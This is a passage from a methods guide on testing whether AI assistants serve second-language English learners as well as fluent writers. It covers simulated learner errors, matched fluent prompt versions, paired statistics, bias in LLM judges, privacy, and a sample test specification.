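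*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored how well the rate and types of errors in simulated essays matched those of 15 real learners. GPT-5.4, given information about each learner, scored 0.514. A model with 4 billion parameters and no special training scored 0.513, and training it on real learners' writing raised this to 0.562. GPT-5.4's greater general ability therefore didn't make it better at imitating learners' errors. However, a test of an assistant usually needs errors that are realistic only for a group, which is easier than matching one person.

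Nguyen trained a model on essays in which people or software had marked the errors. The model produced a broadly realistic mix of error types, but usually fewer errors per 100 words than real learners make. The difference tended to be larger at lower proficiency levels. A test built this way could underestimate beginners' difficulties, whereas Trans-EnV probably overestimates them.

Simulated writing can look real to people without being realistic, so it is better to compare its error rates, error types and sentence length with those of real writing by people with the same first language and level. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), reviewers took 83.7% of model-written programs for students' work. They also rated the simulated errors as more plausible than real ones (4.27 against 3.78 on average). The model tended to write programs with one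 tidy misconception, while the students' mistakes were messier. Programming isn't second-language writing, but a reader who expects Russians to drop every article might similarly mistake simulated text that does so for real writing.

### Making matched fluent versions

Writing a fluent version of a real learner's prompt is safer than adding errors to fluent English, because the errors in a learner's prompt are certain to be real. The editor should be bilingual and know what the learner said they wanted. The editor can change the wording but mustn't add facts.

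That rule is difficult to follow when the prompt is ambiguous. If the editor changes "says that has to pay the cleaning" to "says that my sister has to pay for the cleaning", the fluent version contains something that the original doesn't. Making three versions solves this:

- The original: "The landlord spoke with my sister and says that has to pay the cleaning."
- The same information in fluent English: "The landlord spoke to my sister and says the cleaning has to be paid for."
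- The full meaning: "The landlord spoke to my sister and says that she has to pay for the cleaning."

The wording accounts for the difference in results between the original and the second version, and the missing information accounts for any further difference between the second and third. FABLE could not fully separate these two effects.

For mixed-language prompts, Gupta and colleagues describe using a model to turn naturally mixed text into a single language. This avoids the unnatural language switches found in generated mixtures. A fair comparison needs a version in each of the mixed languages, not just English.

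To check that the fluent version keeps the original meaning, one speaker of the writer's first language could read only the original and another only the fluent version. Each would write down what the writer wants, and a third person would compare the two notes. This is more likely to reveal a lost "not" or a changed date than asking one reader whether two similar sentences mean the same thing.

Some readers should have a different first language from the prompt's writer. A Spanish speaker may recognise *fianza* behind "bail" so easily that they miss how confusing the English is. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) describes a useful model, an archive of 140 learner essays. Eighty trained raters with varied first languages and occupations judged each essay on qualities such as intelligibility, without using native speakers as the standard. Most teams could manage with far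 fewer raters.

### Running the test and comparing pairs

The team should enter each prompt in a new conversation with memory switched off, using the same settings for both versions. They should record the exact model and the date, and run each version several times to allow for random variation.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 requests right in fluent form and 380 right in learner form (the numbers are invented). The totals hide what happened to individual requests:

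| | Learner version right | Learner version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent version right | 355 | 45 |
| Fluent version wrong | 25 | 75 |

The model lost 45 correct answers and gained 25, so the gap is (45 − 25) / 500, or 4 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much that gap would vary between samples of requests, is:

standard error = √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n

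Here the standard error is √(70 − 0.8) / 500, or about 1.66 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the gap, from about 0.7 to 7.3 points. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

An analyst who treated the two sets of answers as independent samples would use a different formula:

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500)

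This gives about 2.6 points and an interval from −1.1 to 9.1. The interval includes zero, so the analyst might conclude that the model treats the two versions equally. The second formula allows for one set happening to contain harder requests, which can't happen in a paired test because both sets contain the same requests.

Even with pairing, results for small groups are unreliable. If the 500 requests came equally from speakers of five first languages, each group would have only 100. A group that lost 9 answers and gained 5 would have the same 4-point gap, but its interval would run from −3.3 to 11.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap in one group, a team would need about 680 requests from that group, if results changed as often as they do here. Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false finding. With ten groups and no real gap in any of them, there is about a 40%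 chance that at least one interval will exclude zero.

The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. If ten people wrote 50 requests each, one person's habits could affect a tenth of the results. In that case, the team should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling the writers, keeping each person's requests together.

### What to score besides accuracy

A correct answer may still arrive in the wrong language or after three unnecessary questions. The team should record these separately:

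| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Intent recovered | Whether the answer deals with what the writer said they wanted |
| Reply language | Whether it is the language the writer expected |
| Needless questions | Questions about anything that human readers found clear |
| Refusals | Harmless requests refused and harmful ones answered |
| Tone | Condescension, or unrequested remarks about the user's English |
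| Turns to success | Messages the user sent before getting a usable answer |

The team should also count how often the assistant should have asked a question but didn't. Otherwise, an assistant that never asks anything would get a perfect score for avoiding needless questions. Raters who judge tone should not know which version of the prompt an answer came from.

Counting turns requires a person to continue the conversation, ideally the one who wrote the request. An average can mislead if it includes only successful conversations. Suppose 100 fluent requests all succeed after an average of 1.5 messages. In learner form, 80 of the same requests succeed, also after an average of 1.5 messages, and the other 20 writers give up. The averages match, but one in five people didn't get what they needed. Reporting the share of people who succeed within one, three and five messages would show this difference.

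### Judges that penalise learner language

Marking thousands of open-ended answers by hand is expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether such judges mark down non-native phrasing. They wrote answers to 20 questions each in maths, programming and essay writing, then reworded them with phrases such as "2x is becoming 8". They told the judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, not to penalise grammar or style.

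Even when told to ignore style, Llama scored essays with non-native phrasing 1.35 points lower out of 10, and Qwen scored them 0.90 lower. In maths and programming, the only statistically significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40 points in maths. Rewording may have made some of the essays less persuasive, so the whole penalty isn't necessarily bias, but telling a judge to ignore style is clearly not enough to make it fair.

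The judge marks the assistant's answer, but learner language can still affect the mark if the judge sees the user's prompt, or if the answer rightly keeps some of the user's wording, as a light correction of an essay should. Showing the judge a fluent version of the prompt with every answer, as Zhou and colleagues did in FABLE, removes the influence of the learner's prompt. But a judge that sees only the fluent version can't tell whether a clarifying question was reasonable, so people should mark that separately.

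A team can measure the bias by giving the judge the same answer twice, once with the learner prompt and once with the fluent one. Since the answer is the same, any consistent difference in the marks comes from the judge.

The writer's first language may matter too. Gayed used a Gemma 3 model trained to mark essays to score all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11. Within each of the three bands based on examiners' marks, writers with European first languages got higher scores than those with East Asian ones. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in essay quality, because the bands are wide. The top band included 61% of German speakers' essays and 17% of Japanese speakers' essays, so the German speakers' middle-band essays may also have been nearer the top of that band.

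Judges can also favour a language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked seven models to choose between an answer in English and one in another language. Most favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English and others favoured that language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges are inconsistent when they mark the same content in different languages, especially languages with little training data. A team should therefore check the reply language separately and not ask a judge whether a Spanish answer is better than an English one.

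People should mark a sample of the answers for each group and for both versions. Reusens and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between their judge's marks and human marks on 100 answers. A single overall correlation can't show whether a judge is harsher towards one group, because the judge could rank answers much as people do and still take half a point off every answer to a learner prompt.

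### Consent, privacy and caricature

People who share their chat logs may not have agreed to let strangers study their English. The team should tell writers whether it will publish their prompts, send them to outside companies or use them to train models, and it should let writers withdraw. Learner corpora have their own terms of use, so the team should check whether it may send the essays in them to a commercial model.

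Requests about landlords, illnesses or visas can contain names, addresses and other private details. The team should replace these with invented ones, using the same replacements in both versions. The writer can still be identifiable after that, because models can identify a writer's first language even after light correction. In a small data set, a rare first language combined with an occupation and a city could identify one person.

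Invented learner English can also turn into caricature, like the biography of the Russian villager Alexei. Tests built from such text measure how a model reacts to a stereotype, and publishing the text as an example of how Russians write could insult the people the tests are meant to help. People who share the supposed writer's first language should be able to reject prompts that no one they know would write. The test set should also include prompts from highly fluent non-native writers.

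### A specification for a first test

A team could run the following test for two first languages. The suggested sample sizes are based on the calculation above, with some allowance for discarded prompts and for similarities between requests by the same person.

1. Recruit 100 adults for each first language, with 25 at each of four levels of English from A2 to C1. Use a placement test, pay everyone and get separate consent for testing and for publication.
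2. Give each person eight everyday situations, described in their first language. For each one, they say in that language what they want, then type a request in English with the device and tools they normally use. They may mix languages.
3. Replace private details. Have a bilingual editor write a fluent version with the same information, and another with the full meaning if anything is missing or unclear. For mixed prompts, add a version in the first language.
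4. Have separate readers write down what each version asks for. Correct or discard pairs that don't match, and report how many were discarded and why.
5. Run every version three times in new conversations, in random order. Record the model, date, settings and system instructions.
6. Score accuracy and the six other measures. For 100 requests in each language group, have the writers continue the conversation for up to five messages.
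7. If an LLM judge does the scoring, have people mark 200 answers from each language group, half of them to learner prompts. Give the judge 100 answers twice, with the prompts swapped.
8. Report the answers lost and gained, the gap and its 95% interval for each first language, resampling by writer. Show results by level of English as well, but treat them as exploratory, because each level has only 200 requests per language.
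9. Publish the instructions, the scoring rules and the prompts whose writers agreed. Keep some prompts private for later tests, in case the published ones end up in training data.
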